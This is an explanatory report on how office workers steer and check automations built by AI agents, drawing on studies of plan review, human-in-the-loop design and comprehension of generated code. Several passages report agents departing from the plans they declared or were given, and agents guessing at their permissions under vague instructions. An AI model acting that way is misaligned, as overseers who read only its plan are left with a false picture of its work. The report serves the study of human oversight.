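# Human control over workplace automations built by AI agents

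## What agent-built workflows are and what it means to control one

An agent-built workflow is an office automation that an AI agent has assembled from a person's request. A workflow is a sequence of steps that software runs when a trigger occurs, such as the arrival of an email. An AI agent is an AI model that plans and carries out several steps with software tools, without instructions for each one. Building a workflow used to require writing code or arranging the steps on a screen. Now an office worker can describe the job in a sentence or two, and the agent chooses the trigger, writes the steps and connects the required mailbox or database.

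An automation can keep running long after the conversation in which an agent built it, often under the worker's own account. Eventually the worker will want it to behave differently, for example because a supplier has changed its invoices or a manager has changed a policy. Steering an automation means changing what it does and how it does it, which an off switch alone doesn't allow. How far workers can steer depends partly on what the agent built and partly on what the software and the employer allow them to do.

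### The parts of a workflow

Every workflow starts with a trigger. In its documentation for Copilot Studio, a product for building agents and automations, Microsoft lists three kinds: a person starting the workflow by hand, a schedule, or an event such as an email from a manager. One or more actions follow, each a single task such as posting a message or adding an item to a list. The builder can also add conditions, which determine the path the work takes, and loops, which repeat a step. Connectors link the steps to outside services, so a workflow can send an email or move money.

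Take an accounts clerk whose firm receives supplier invoices by email. The clerk asks an agent to build a workflow that reads each invoice, matches it to an order and schedules the payment. The agent might produce this:

1. The trigger is an email with an attachment reaching the invoices mailbox.
2. An AI model reads the attachment and extracts the supplier, the amount and the order number.
3. A connector looks up that order in the purchasing system.
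4. A condition compares the two amounts. If they differ by more than 2%, the invoice goes on a list for the clerk.
5. Otherwise a second connector schedules the payment for the due date.

The agent chose the 2% tolerance itself; the clerk never mentioned that figure. The agent needed some tolerance because invoices often differ from orders by a delivery charge or a rounding error.

The example is invented, but firms already run automations like it. In a May 2026 product update, Microsoft describes one at Graebel, a company that manages employee relocations. An agent reads emailed relocation requests, checks them against business rules, enters them in Graebel's own system and escalates the exceptions. *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) mentions an agent that OpenAI's accounting team built to prepare parts of the month-end close, including journal entries and balance sheet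 reconciliations. Both vendors are describing their own products, so their accounts are evidence that such systems exist, but not that they work well.

### Who writes the steps, and when

People use the phrase "AI workflow" for three arrangements that leave a person quite different things to inspect.

In one kind of automation, a person builds the workflow and puts an AI step inside it. *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (Tang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) studied 6,003 workflows of this general type, all public templates for n8n, a platform on which users connect services by drawing a diagram. One template checks a Gmail inbox every 15 minutes. It uses a language model to sort each message into a category such as high priority, inquiry or billing, then drafts a reply using a separate prompt for each category. Drafts for billing messages confirm the amount, due date and invoice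 number. The workflow labels the message and saves the draft without sending it.

Anyone who opens the file behind that diagram can see every step, setting and connection, including details that the diagram leaves out, such as the 15-minute interval. The file does not show how the workflow behaves in use, including how the model will answer a future email. Tang and colleagues treat the file as evidence of design only, because a workflow may include a fallback path that never runs on real inputs.

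In the clerk's invoice workflow, by contrast, an agent writes the steps once and ordinary software then runs them. The Workflows agent in Microsoft Copilot is one current product that works this way. It turns a user's typed request into a workflow that the user can open in a visual designer and test. According to Microsoft's help page, updated in April 2026, an activity page then shows whether each step of each run succeeded or failed. The help page also warns that the agent may pick the wrong site or channel when names are similar, and that it cannot automatically fix errors in existing workflows. The agent supports only a limited set of Microsoft services, so a clerk who needed to reach a separate accounting system would have to use a tool that connects to more services.

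Microsoft calls the comparable flows in Copilot Studio "deterministic", meaning that the same input always produces the same output. This is true of the lookup and the 2% rule in the clerk's workflow. It is less true of the step that reads the invoice, because a language model can read the same smudged total differently on different occasions. Microsoft's list of available actions also includes AI steps like this one. The clerk can inspect as much of the workflow as the builder of an n8n template can, but somebody else designed what the clerk is reading.

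In the remaining arrangement, an agent works out what to do each time it runs instead of following fixed steps. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks, does this with scheduled tasks. According to Anthropic's *Schedule recurring tasks in Claude Cowork*, Claude saves the user's prompt as the task's instructions, and each run is a new session that follows them. Microsoft has moved part of Copilot Studio in the same direction. Its *Agents overview* describes a new version in which the maker describes the agent instead of building explicit flows and branching logic, and the system generates the underlying configuration.

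A person can read such an agent's instructions, see which tools it may use and review the results of past runs, but cannot read the steps it will take next Monday because they do not exist yet. If the clerk had set up the invoice task this way, the 2% tolerance might not be written down anywhere. The agent might accept a 3% difference one day and query it on another, and the clerk would have no rule to correct. The clerk could add a tolerance to the instructions, and a capable model would probably follow it, but no software would enforce it.

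Weber (2026), in *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems*, draws the line in the same place. In a workflow somebody defines the sequence in advance, possibly with branches, and no model composes it during the run. Weber surveyed 22 systems, largely from vendors' descriptions, and recorded where the user can intervene in each form. In workflows with AI steps that point was an optional checkpoint. In coding agents, which choose their own steps in a loop, the user saw the final result only. (Weber also uses "agent" more loosely, for any component that takes a prompt and returns a response.)

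Real products mix these arrangements. The redesigned Copilot Studio lets a builder place an agent as a step in an otherwise fixed workflow, for decisions that Microsoft says simple if-then logic cannot capture. It is therefore safer to assess what a person can inspect at each step than in the product as a whole.

### From macros to agent builders

Office workers have automated their own tasks since at least the 1980s, when spreadsheet users began writing macros, short stored sequences of commands that the program replays. Robotic process automation, which spread through large firms in the 2010s, extended the idea across programs with software "robots" that click and type in existing applications as a clerk would. Low-code platforms grew over the same period and let trained users who are not programmers assemble a workflow from ready-made blocks. Weber notes that this class of software is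 older than the current AI agents, and that many of the established platforms have since added blocks that call a language model.

These tools were rigid. A changed web page or a moved button could break a robot, and automations needed constant maintenance. Vendors now sell agents partly as a fix for these problems.

Mainstream office software has only recently let people build automations by conversation. In October 2025 Microsoft (2025) announced that employees could create apps, workflows and agents in its 365 Copilot by describing what they wanted. Google's Workspace Studio similarly automates tasks across Gmail, Docs and Sheets from plain-language descriptions, and Pacific University's *Google Workspace Studio* help page says that all of the university's students, staff and faculty have access. OpenAI released a preview of its workspace agents in April 2026 and has since made them generally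 available to business and education customers. Microsoft's Workflows agent was still in an early-access programme when the company updated its help page in April 2026.

With each of these changes, the person who wants the automation builds less of it. Recording a macro requires performing every step, but someone who describes an outcome to an agent may never have thought about the steps.

### How many workers use them

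Most American workers have now used AI on the job, though many use it rarely. In August 2026, 53% used it at least a few times a year, including 32% who used it a few times a week or more and 16% who used it daily, according to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* tracker, which draws on random samples of US employees. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026), 55% of workers said in March that they had used AI for at least one of 11 job tasks, and 27% had used it for administrative work.

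Automation is a much smaller part of this. Kemp's *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* reports Gallup's results for the second quarter of 2026, when 52% of employees used AI and 16% of those users, or roughly 8% of all employees, applied it to automation. Among AI users, the share was 21% for those who used it at least a few times a week and 8% for the rest. In Section's *The AI Proficiency Report* (2026), a somewhat higher 13% of workers said they build AI automations, while fewer than 10% could say even roughly what an AI agent is. Section sells AI training, so it has a reason to stress how little workers know. Neither figure separates workflows that an agent built from those that people assembled themselves, so the number of workers in the clerk's position is uncertain.

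Handing work to AI is more common than building automations. *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (Epoch AI, 2026) surveyed 1,106 employed US adults in July 2026 and found that 20% used AI for at least one task that a coworker or contractor used to do. Among people whose jobs include maintaining records, the listed task closest to the clerk's, 25% used AI for it, compared with 57% of people whose jobs include designing software and computer systems. That gap is one reason so much of the research on working with agents concerns software developers, and why its results need care when applied to an accounts office.

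AI use is lower when measured as a share of firms than as a share of workers, because small firms count as much as large ones, and large firms, which employ more people, are more likely to adopt AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) puts AI use at about 18% of US businesses in April 2026. Of the firms using AI, 66% said that it only assisted with tasks and neither replaced nor created any. In the European Union, the share of businesses using AI rose from 7.7% in 2021 to 20.0% in 2025, according to the data portal data.europa.eu.

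### Three kinds of control

Once the invoice workflow is running, "the clerk controls it" could mean several things.

The clerk might be able to stop or correct a single run. For example, if a supplier's goods arrive broken, the clerk could cancel the payment the workflow has scheduled. This doesn't change the workflow, so it will handle the supplier's next invoice in the same way.

Changing the workflow's rules gives the clerk more control because it affects all later runs, and most steering happens this way. For example, the clerk can lower the tolerance from 2% to zero, or add a condition that sends every invoice from a new supplier to the list.

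Another decision is whether to automate the task at all. This includes the original choice to hand invoice matching to software and any later choice to take back some or all of the invoices.

A worker can hold one of these powers without the others. If the finance department shares a single agent, a clerk may be able to reject a payment but not edit the agent's instructions. Current products make that split easy. OpenAI, for example, lets administrators of its larger plans decide separately who may use, build and share agents. Conversely, a clerk may have full editing rights but no chance to reject a payment, because the workflow pays at six in the morning and the clerk can't fix the rule until nine. A clerk who can do both may still be unable to opt out of the workflow, because the finance director requires all invoices to go through it.

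The director's control is also incomplete. Someone with the authority to end the automation may not know where the tolerance is set, or that there is one, and so can keep or scrap the workflow but can't improve it.

Workers who build small automations for themselves come closest to holding all three. In Claude Cowork, a user can edit, pause or delete a scheduled task, and Microsoft's Workflows agent lets people turn off or remove their own workflows. On workplace accounts, however, administrators decide whether employees get these tools, and firms differ in whom they allow to build workflows.

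### Human in the loop and supervision

A person can stop or correct a run in two ways. With a human in the loop, a person must decide before the automation continues, as when the clerk has to approve each payment the invoice workflow prepares. Under supervision, the automation runs by itself while a person watches and can step in, as when the workflow schedules payments and the clerk looks through the day's list each afternoon.

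If the clerk is too busy to check payments, a workflow with the clerk in the loop pays late, because each payment waits for approval. A supervised workflow still pays on time, but it also sends any incorrect payments the clerk would have stopped.

Weber observes that workflows typically run unattended and that nobody inspects the intermediate results except at checkpoints the builder chose to add. Microsoft and OpenAI both offer approval steps as checkpoints, though Tang and colleagues found such steps relatively uncommon in the public n8n templates.

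Some settings fall between the two. A Claude Cowork user can mark a connected tool as "Always ask". According to Anthropic, if a scheduled task reaches that tool when nobody is there to answer, it may wait or finish without using the tool. In the clerk's case, the second outcome would mean that the run finished without scheduling a payment, which is safe enough as long as somebody notices.

A workflow can also combine the two forms, sending an invoice to the clerk for a decision only when the amount is large or the model's confidence is low. Whoever sets these thresholds determines which invoices the clerk sees. The thresholds are among the workflow's rules, so a clerk who approves payments may have no say in them.

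## Stating the task and reviewing the plan

A worker can start steering an agent-built workflow before it exists. The worker describes the task, the agent may ask questions and propose a plan, and the worker edits the plan before the agent builds from it. Rules are easiest to change at this stage because nothing has run and no money has moved. But the worker has to know which rules to state, and people who have done a job for years stop noticing many of the rules they follow.

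### From request to build

Suppose the accounts clerk's office guards against fraud by holding the first invoice from any new supplier until somebody has phoned to confirm the bank details. The clerk doesn't mention this rule when asking for the invoice workflow, because the clerk thinks of it as part of paying an invoice.

The agent may then ask, for example, which mailbox to watch, or whether to pay on receipt or on the due date. It has less reason to ask about new suppliers, since nothing in the request suggests that they are different. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) describes a procedure that prompts an agent to look for ambiguities after reading a plan it intends to carry out. If the agent finds an unresolved choice with real consequences, it must ask the user before doing any work that depends on the answer. This would preserve the clerk's rule only if the agent recognised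 that it was making a choice.

The plan comes next. It has the five steps described earlier, ending with "schedule the payment for the due date". The workflow needs bank details to pay a supplier for the first time, and the agent has decided to take them from the invoice. That is a reasonable guess for anyone who doesn't know the office's rule, but the rule exists to prevent it. The guess may not appear in the plan, because a five-line summary leaves out most of the settings.

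The clerk now does a plan review, which means checking the proposed steps before the agent builds or runs anything. Every step listed is correct, so the clerk can catch the problem only by noticing that one is missing.

Suppose the clerk does notice, and adds "hold any invoice from a new supplier". The agent must now decide what "new" means. If it looks for earlier payments under the same name, the workflow will hold invoices from a long-standing supplier that has just rebranded. It will also pay a fraudster who uses a familiar supplier's name with a different account number. The clerk would do better to give the reason along with the rule, so that the agent checks the bank details.

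Finally, the agent builds the workflow, which should include the clerk's extra line as a condition. If the agent leaves the line out, the workflow will differ from the one the clerk approved.

### Requirements that nobody states

Software developers run into the same difficulty, and researchers have studied them far more closely than office workers. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews of about an hour each with 17 experienced developers, held in July and August 2025. All used coding agents for work at least weekly, and 12 worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did. The interviewees struggled to judge how much to spell out. One kept telling the agent to write in the programming language Python, although that seemed obvious. Others pointed out that experienced programmers attend to security, speed and ease of maintenance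 without being asked. An agent might not infer these requirements as a human colleague would.

An agent can also follow an instruction too literally. One developer gave the example of a route planner that includes a break. If the developer asks for a stop at a particular place, the agent writes that one stop into the program, when the developer wanted a general setting for how long to stop. Similarly, an accounts clerk might write "hold the invoices from Harlow Ltd, they're new" and get a workflow that holds Harlow's invoices forever but pays the next new supplier immediately.

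It isn't realistic to write down every instruction in advance. The developers didn't always know how much guidance an agent would need, and at some point explaining takes more effort than the agent saves. The agent fills in whatever the instructions leave out. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026), a study of coding-agent logs from seven projects, cites earlier research in which agents with underspecified instructions guessed at what they were allowed to do.

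### Why developers put so much work into planning

The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed responded by doing more before the agent started work. They drafted plans with it, broke large jobs into pieces small enough to test separately, and sometimes wrote the crucial lines of code themselves to show what they meant. They hoped to have less to review and repair afterwards.

A later study, *The Work Behind Delegation* (Park, Arvi and colleagues, 2026), found the same habit. The researchers watched 19 experienced developers work with their usual agents for about 40 minutes each on tasks from their own projects. The developers thought aloud as they worked and then drew diagrams of how they supervised the agent. Many repeated the planning stage several times before handing the agent any work. The researchers then read 102 Reddit threads with 12,912 comments, mostly from forums devoted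 to two coding agents. They found developers deliberately concentrating their effort in planning so that they could let agents run for longer and correct them less.

Some techniques in those threads directly address unstated requirements. One developer had the agent interview them about a feature until it had no questions left. Others asked a second AI model to criticize a draft plan, since two models may not make the same assumptions. Before any work began, developers also listed what the agent must not touch or wrote an example of the result they wanted. For example, the clerk could give the agent three old invoices, including one from a supplier that was new at the time, and state what should happen to each.

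The developers on Reddit also turned corrections they kept repeating into reusable instructions. One kept a file of every mistake the agent had made, with a standing instruction to add to it. Another noted that an agent can read written guidance and still give it little weight as a session grows longer. That developer therefore preferred small programs that run automatically at set points, whether or not the agent treats them as relevant. The clerk could save the new-supplier rule in standing instructions so that the next workflow starts with it. But someone has to discover the missing rule first, and a written instruction works only if the agent applies it.

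The benefit of this planning is less certain. The findings about concentrated effort and reusable instructions come from the Reddit threads, which the researchers chose because they contained the most talk about supervision. The threads therefore overrepresent enthusiasts, and nobody checked the posters' claims of agents running unattended for days. Planning had not replaced checking, either. In a first sample of 30 threads, the researchers marked 366 passages about reviewing finished work and 204 about planning. Park and colleagues leave it to future studies to test whether more planning reduces later correction.

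### Treating the plan as the work

Once developers have put this much work into a plan, many rely on it instead of checking what the agent did. Dhanorkar and colleagues found developers treating the plan as a faithful account of the agent's work and judging the result by how good the plan looked, citing five of their 17 interviewees. One of the five described just looking at the plan, objecting to anything that seemed wrong, and not caring what the agent did in between.

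Reviewing the plan instead of the code takes much less reading. A plan is perhaps a page of plain language, while the code may run to thousands of lines that the developer didn't write. Each correction can also change several parts of the code, so a careful reviewer would have to read it all again. For an office worker who can't read code, the plan may be the only understandable description of the workflow.

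Reviewing the plan works if the plan is right and the agent follows it. The clerk's missing rule shows how a plan can be wrong. Two recent studies tested whether agents follow their plans, and both found that they often don't.

Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, analysed 21,120 runs in which an agent tried to fix real software bugs. The standard plan, written by the agent's designers, had four stages: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, fix the bug, and check the fix. The researchers ran four AI models with that plan, without it, and with six altered versions. The software did not force the models to follow the plan, and compliance varied. GPT-5 mini usually skipped the reproducing test, especially on easier bugs. Another model, Devstral-small, still wrote that test before the fix when an altered plan placed it afterwards.

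The standard plan helped overall, and repeating it to the agent every five steps helped further. A plan with a stage missing led to worse results than having no plan, so deleting steps can be risky. Departing from the plan was not always a mistake, however. Each model fixed some bugs only when it had no plan, and GPT-5 mini seemed to follow the plan more closely when a bug was hard. Even when a departure helps, someone who has read only the plan will have a false picture of what happened.

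The agents in that study followed somebody else's plan, whereas *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) looked at plans that agents had written for themselves. Each agent wrote a plan, then worked through the task one action at a time, with the plan in view but nothing to enforce it. The researchers counted a run as faithful only if it carried out all the checkable steps in the stated order, with extra actions allowed in between. According to their summary, 22–45% of runs were faithful on three of the four sets of tasks, though their detailed results include one model at 12%. Agents did better on the fourth set, which involved using websites. They followed longer plans less often. On simulated household tasks, they kept to 37–50% of plans with four or five steps, but 5–21% of plans with six or seven.

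These percentages are rough, because the researchers' automatic check agreed only modestly with two human judges, who agreed no better with each other. Neither study included the strongest current models, which may follow their plans more closely. The finding that an agent given a plan won't necessarily follow it should still apply to other agents.

On the household tasks, one model's success rate rose from 48% to 92% when a program, rather than the agent, controlled the order of work. Part of that gain probably came from extra attempts, because the best-performing version tried several plans and kept the most promising result.

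The risk to the clerk depends on which kind of automation the agent sets up. With a fixed workflow, the agent can depart from the plan only while building, and the clerk can then check the finished steps for the condition about new suppliers. An agent that works out its steps on each run can depart from the plan on any invoice, so the plan the clerk approved in March may be a poor guide to what it does in June.

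### What happens when users edit the plan

Interviews can show what people do with plans, but not whether it works. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports an experiment on that question with 248 people recruited online. Each participant worked through six everyday tasks with an AI agent in a simulation: exchanging currency, paying a credit card bill, booking a television repair, setting alarms, booking flights and planning a trip.

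The researchers varied whether participants could edit the agent's plan before the agent started, and whether they checked each action as the agent proposed it. This produced four groups of 60 to 64 people. Participants who couldn't edit the plan had to use it as written. Those who checked actions could correct or replace them, while for the rest the agent ran by itself. The plans for the currency, credit card and repair tasks contained flaws, and the other three were correct. After seeing or editing each plan, participants said whether they trusted it to produce the right outcome.

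Participants could hardly tell the good plans from the bad ones. Among those who couldn't edit the plans, an average of 87% trusted the flawed plans and 87% trusted the correct ones, even though all the flawed plans were for tasks that people in a pilot study had rated as riskier. The plans were tidy and covered most of what the task required, which He and colleagues suggest made them convincing. Participants who could edit the plans were no more discerning. In both groups, trust was justified about half the time, the same as if they had trusted every plan.

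Editing helped with one flawed plan and damaged some good ones. The currency plan put two transactions into a single step, but the agent could perform only one action per step, so it always missed a transaction. Nobody who had to use that plan as written got the right result, while 10–13% of those who could edit it did. On the alarm task, where the plan was correct, editing lowered the success rate from 89–95% to 75–82%.

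Checking the agent's actions helped most on the trip task, where the plan was correct but the agent tended to choose an unsuitable itinerary. Among people who used the plan as written, checking raised the success rate from 6% to 23%. Across all six tasks, however, none of the four arrangements was reliably better than the others, and taking part in both stages was more tiring.

| Could edit the plan | Could check each action | Correct results across the six tasks |
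|---|---|---|
| No | No | 54% |
| No | Yes | 53% |
| Yes | No | 47% |
| Yes | Yes | 56% |

The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is far weaker than today's models, and got about a third of tasks wrong even when the plan was correct. A current agent would make fewer of these mistakes, so the success rates are out of date. The finding about trust is probably less dated, because it concerns how people read plans, and newer models write plans that are at least as polished.

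The participants also had an advantage over the clerk, because they could compare the plan with a written description of each task, whereas the clerk's rule about new suppliers isn't written down anywhere. But the clerk has advantages too, knowing the job and having a stake in the consequences. The participants' tasks weren't their own, and a good plan earned them a bonus of only five pence.

A more obvious remedy is to have the agent list its assumptions. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tried this with an interface for checking an agent's work that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their final judgements were not meaningfully more accurate. Still, an entry such as "bank details: taken from the invoice" would give the clerk a chance to object,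 which the five-line plan didn't.

### Is the plan the best place to steer?

The best experimental support for steering at the plan stage comes from *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which compared four ways of overseeing agents that operate a computer, with 48 participants working on live websites. Agents took fewer problematic actions when oversight centred on a plan. Once such an action appeared, however, plan-based oversight did not improve people's ability to correct it as much. Participants' accounts suggest that stepping in depended partly on recognising that a risky moment called for a decision. Web tasks are closer to office work than bug-fixing is, so this result probably applies to the clerk more than the studies of developers do.

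The main objection is that some requirements become visible only when the work runs. One developer whom Park and colleagues observed said that a plan can't capture their full intent. The agent guesses the rest, and the developer discovers those guesses only when reviewing the result. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that users' standards for a correct result also shifted as they went along, so even a plan that perfectly matched the original request could end up wrong.

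*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues more generally that somebody has to judge an agent's actions while it is working. People use agents to handle situations that nobody has specified step by step, so nobody can list in advance everything an agent might do or every way it might fail. The argument is strongest for agents that choose their steps afresh on each run. A fixed workflow has a limited number of paths, which the clerk could in principle check one by one, although the invoices can still contain something unexpected.

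The evidence favours planning for requirements that the worker already knows about, such as a spending limit or an account that the agent must never touch. It gives much weaker support for approving a plan and then leaving the workflow alone. A participant in the experiment by He and colleagues sensibly suggested instead making a plan, testing it, watching what happens, and returning to the plan. Other researchers are building tools for this kind of joint planning. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026) tested one with 13 people at an industry research lab.

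Developers are well placed to work this way because they can often write automatic tests for the result they want. An office worker may have no equivalent, but the clerk could run the new workflow on last month's invoices with the payment step switched off. If one of those invoices came from a new supplier, the clerk would see the workflow preparing to pay an account that nobody had confirmed. If none did, the trial would appear to succeed, and the clerk would not discover the missing rule before a new supplier sent an invoice.

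## Understanding and checking what the agent has built

A worker who can't read an automation can still switch it off. Changing it is harder, because the worker has to know which part causes the unwanted behaviour. An agent can make the edit, but the worker must ask for the right one and then judge whether the agent made it.

Suppose the clerk's invoice workflow is supposed to send her any invoice that is more than 2% above or below the order, but the condition the agent wrote is wrong. It subtracts the invoice from the order and checks whether the result is more than 2% of the order. If the order is for £1,000 and the invoice is for £900, the result is 10%, so the invoice goes on the clerk's list. If the invoice is for £1,100, the result is minus 10%, which is below 2%, so the workflow pays it, as it would any overcharge, however large.

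When the clerk notices an overpayment, they naturally conclude that the workflow is too lenient and ask the agent to allow no difference at all. The agent changes 2% to zero. More invoices now reach the list, but all of them are for less than the order, and the overcharges still go through. The longer list makes the change seem to have worked. A capable agent might spot the real mistake while editing, but a clerk who can't read the condition would have to trust that it had.

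### Four ways to show the same workflow

The clerk might see the workflow as code, a diagram, or a plain-language summary, or through samples of its output, and the faulty condition looks different in each.

| What the clerk sees | How the faulty condition appears | Errors it can reveal | Errors it can hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | (order − invoice) / order > 0.02 | Any mistake in the fixed steps, if the clerk can read code | How an AI step will read a future invoice |
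| Diagram | A box labelled "Amounts differ by more than 2%?" | Missing or misplaced steps, such as no branch for new suppliers | Mistakes in the settings behind a box |
| Summary | "Invoices that differ from the order by more than 2% go to the clerk" | Rules the clerk disagrees with, such as the 2% itself | Any difference between the description and the workflow |
| Sample outputs | A payment of £1,100 for a £1,000 order, if the sample includes one | Wrong results in the cases tried | Everything outside the sample, and the cause of a wrong result |

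A programmer could find the mistake in the code, but someone with only a little training might not. *I Would Have Written My Code Differently* (Zi, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 32 university students who had completed one introductory programming course. The students read a description of what a short AI-generated program should do, then predicted what the program would produce from three inputs. They got all three predictions right in only 32.5% of tasks, and did worse when the program was faulty. At least once, 29 of the 32 expected the program to do what they thought the description called for when it did something else. The researchers suspect automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong, although they had reminded the students that the code might contain bugs. A clerk who knows what the 2% condition is for could likewise assume that the code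 applies it correctly.

*Direct Manipulation and Natural Language Programming, Together at Last?* (2026) reports that the amount of generated code made it harder for participants to judge whether it was correct, and that near-novices found it intimidating. Participants largely ignored the coding assistant's summaries of its edits.

A more serious problem with summaries is that an AI model may describe what a program is meant to do and miss what it actually does. *Using Mutation-Analysis to Examine an LLM's Ability to Summarize Code* (Khatib, 2026) tested this by making small changes to programs and checking whether the model's summary changed to match. On 150 altered versions of 50 short programs, 49.3% of the summaries were accurate. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 76.5% for single functions to 17.3% for more complex programs that run several threads at once. GPT-4 is an old model, and a current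 one should do better on a condition as short as the clerk's. But the clerk can't tell whether a summary is accurate just by reading it.

One remedy is to link each part of the summary to the code it describes. *NaturalEdit* (2025) reports a test of a tool that does this and lets people change a program by editing the summary. Participants rated their own understanding of the AI's edits at a median of 5.5, compared with 4.5 for a simpler tool. These ratings measure confidence, which can be misplaced, as it was for the students who assumed that faulty programs worked.

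### How people misread simple rules

People also have trouble reading rules far simpler than an agent-built workflow. For more than a decade, people have automated lights, locks and online services with "if this happens, then do that" rules, which have the same basic form as the clerk's workflow.

Huang and Cakmak (2015), in *Supporting mental model accuracy in trigger-action programming*, found that people interpreted the same rule inconsistently. One source of confusion is the difference between an event, which happens at a moment, and a state, which lasts. "If an invoice is overdue, email the clerk" might mean one email on the day the invoice becomes overdue or an email every morning until somebody pays it. Bugs can make rules even harder to interpret. In a study described in *How Users Interpret Bugs in Trigger-Action Programming* (2019), 153 people predicted what various rules would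 do, and most of the ten kinds of bug tested made correct predictions less likely.

Correcting a rule is even harder. In *Helping Users Debug Trigger-Action Programs* (2022), Zhang, Zhou and colleagues asked 30 people to fix five sets of nearly correct rules in a simulated smart home. One rule could open a blind while the occupants slept. Ten participants worked unaided, and on four of the five tasks, at most two of those ten fully fixed the rules. In 21 of their 50 sessions, participants misunderstood how the parts of a rule fitted together, and none of those 21 sessions ended in a full correction.

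The other 20 participants used one of two tools that proposed corrected rules, and they generally did better. Even those who misunderstood the rules reached the right correction in more than half of their sessions. But people misread the machine-written rules much more often, for example by taking "above" as "below". The researchers recorded one misreading in the 50 sessions without a tool, 28 in the 50 sessions with one tool, and 18 in the 50 sessions with the other. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people are more likely to misread statements they didn't write, though the tools also gave them more to read. In ten sessions, participants rejected every correct repair the tool offered.

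Zancanaro (2022) found some evidence that explicitly explaining how the software evaluates rules made people better at identifying rules that wouldn't work as intended. These studies mostly concerned homes, where the worst outcome was often an open blind or a dark room. An office workflow is usually longer, but a clerk who deals with invoices every day may reason about them more easily than about motion sensors.

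### Business users checking an AI's analysis

The closest evidence on office workers comes from *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (Virk and Liu, 2025). The study recruited ten people who worked in marketing, sales or business development and used marketing data at least monthly. All had degrees, but none had professional experience of programming or data science.

The participants reviewed eight analyses of 27 weeks of sales and marketing data from an imaginary television company. An AI model had written and run code for each analysis, then explained its methods and results in plain language. Participants saw only the explanation. They restated the method in their own words, then listed any shortcomings they found.

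The conditions favoured careful checking in several respects. Every task carried a highlighted warning that the AI often made mistakes, and the three best performers earned a $6 bonus on top of their $8 pay. The researchers also corrected any explanations that did not match the code, which nobody does for an ordinary office worker.

Some flaws in the analyses, such as an unsuitable statistical method, required technical knowledge to recognise. Others, such as ignoring holidays when explaining peaks in sales, required knowledge of marketing. Others required only careful thought, as in a task where the AI was supposed to find the best price between $800 and $1,200 but tried only $1,000.

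Participants didn't catch any of the flaws consistently, and all ten missed some that could have led to bad business decisions. Five of the ten noticed the problem with the single price. Most overlooked the holidays, despite working in marketing or related fields. When the AI was choosing which factors might predict sales, nobody named a factor it had left out. Nobody objected when it looked for the best advertising budget only within the range the company had already tried.

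A lack of technical knowledge doesn't fully explain the difficulty. Of the 79 flaws participants identified, 72.2% involved technical content, 33.3% involved marketing and 40.7% required expertise in neither (a flaw could belong to more than one group). Participants were better at criticising what was on the page than at noticing omissions. The clerk's missing rule about new suppliers is such an omission.

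Virk and Liu then tested two changes to the explanations with 18 new participants. Each participant saw four analyses divided into clearly marked steps, and four that also gave two alternatives to each of the AI's decisions. Eight of nine people noticed the single-price mistake with the steps alone, but only four of nine did with the alternatives added. Marked steps made little difference to how often people detected other flaws. The alternatives were often too technical to judge, yet on four of the eight tasks the people who saw them found the most flaws, usually ones unrelated to the alternatives. Virk and Liu think the alternatives may have prompted people to look harder, but they treat this as early evidence.

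The comparison of formats is uncertain because there were so few participants and the second survey used a new set of AI answers. The AI model was also much weaker than current ones, which would make fewer of these mistakes. But the first survey is strong evidence that an accurate plain-language explanation and an explicit warning are not enough to make checking reliable. Several participants wanted graphs and concrete results instead of descriptions of statistical methods. The clerk might similarly learn more from ten invoices and their outcomes than from a paragraph about matching rules.

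### What people understand of code they asked for

*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) tested whether someone who has worked with an agent on a program understands it better than an outsider. The participants were 35 students, academics and professional developers.

The study used three small programming tasks, including an invoice calculator. Each participant wrote one program alone, produced another with an AI chat assistant, and only read the description of the third. The first two programs had to pass the researchers' tests. The researchers then planted errors in all three programs, such as a reversed condition or a plus changed to a minus, and asked the participants to find them. Participants hadn't known they would have to find errors, so they had no special reason to study the code.

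| Program | Planted errors found | Average time spent looking |
|---|---|---|
| Written by the participant | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s |
| Produced with the AI assistant | 80.0% | 2 min 33 s |
| Not seen before | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s |

Prompting an AI therefore left people with some understanding of the code, but less than writing it themselves did. Memory explains part of the difference. Participants said they had remembered the original code for 59.3% of the errors they found in programs they had written, compared with 34.3% in programs the AI had generated. People who copied more of the AI's code and pasted more of the task description into their prompts were slower to find errors.

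Ten participants said they had checked the generated code only superficially, and one described the approach as "tests pass, zap, done". Screen recordings showed no obvious increase in checking when participants used the AI, even though it saved them time.

For these small programs, using the AI assistant still saved time overall. Producing a program took about 14.5 minutes with the assistant and nearly 25 without it, while searching for errors took only half a minute longer with it. The drawback was the errors people missed. Oertel and colleagues expect the loss of understanding to matter more in larger systems, but their experiment didn't test that, or how much people would forget over several months.

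The participants could all program, and they had pasted in and corrected the AI's code themselves. A clerk who describes a workflow in two sentences does much less of that work and probably understands the result about as well as a program someone else wrote. This is consistent with a study of 54 students, cited by Oertel and colleagues, in which those who built a website with a coding agent remembered and understood less of their own code than those who used a chatbot.

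### Agents work in code where people work on screen

Agents also tend to do office work in a form that office workers find harder to check. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) compared 48 freelance professionals with four agent set-ups on 16 tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. Three people and all four agents did each task, and the researchers recorded every action.

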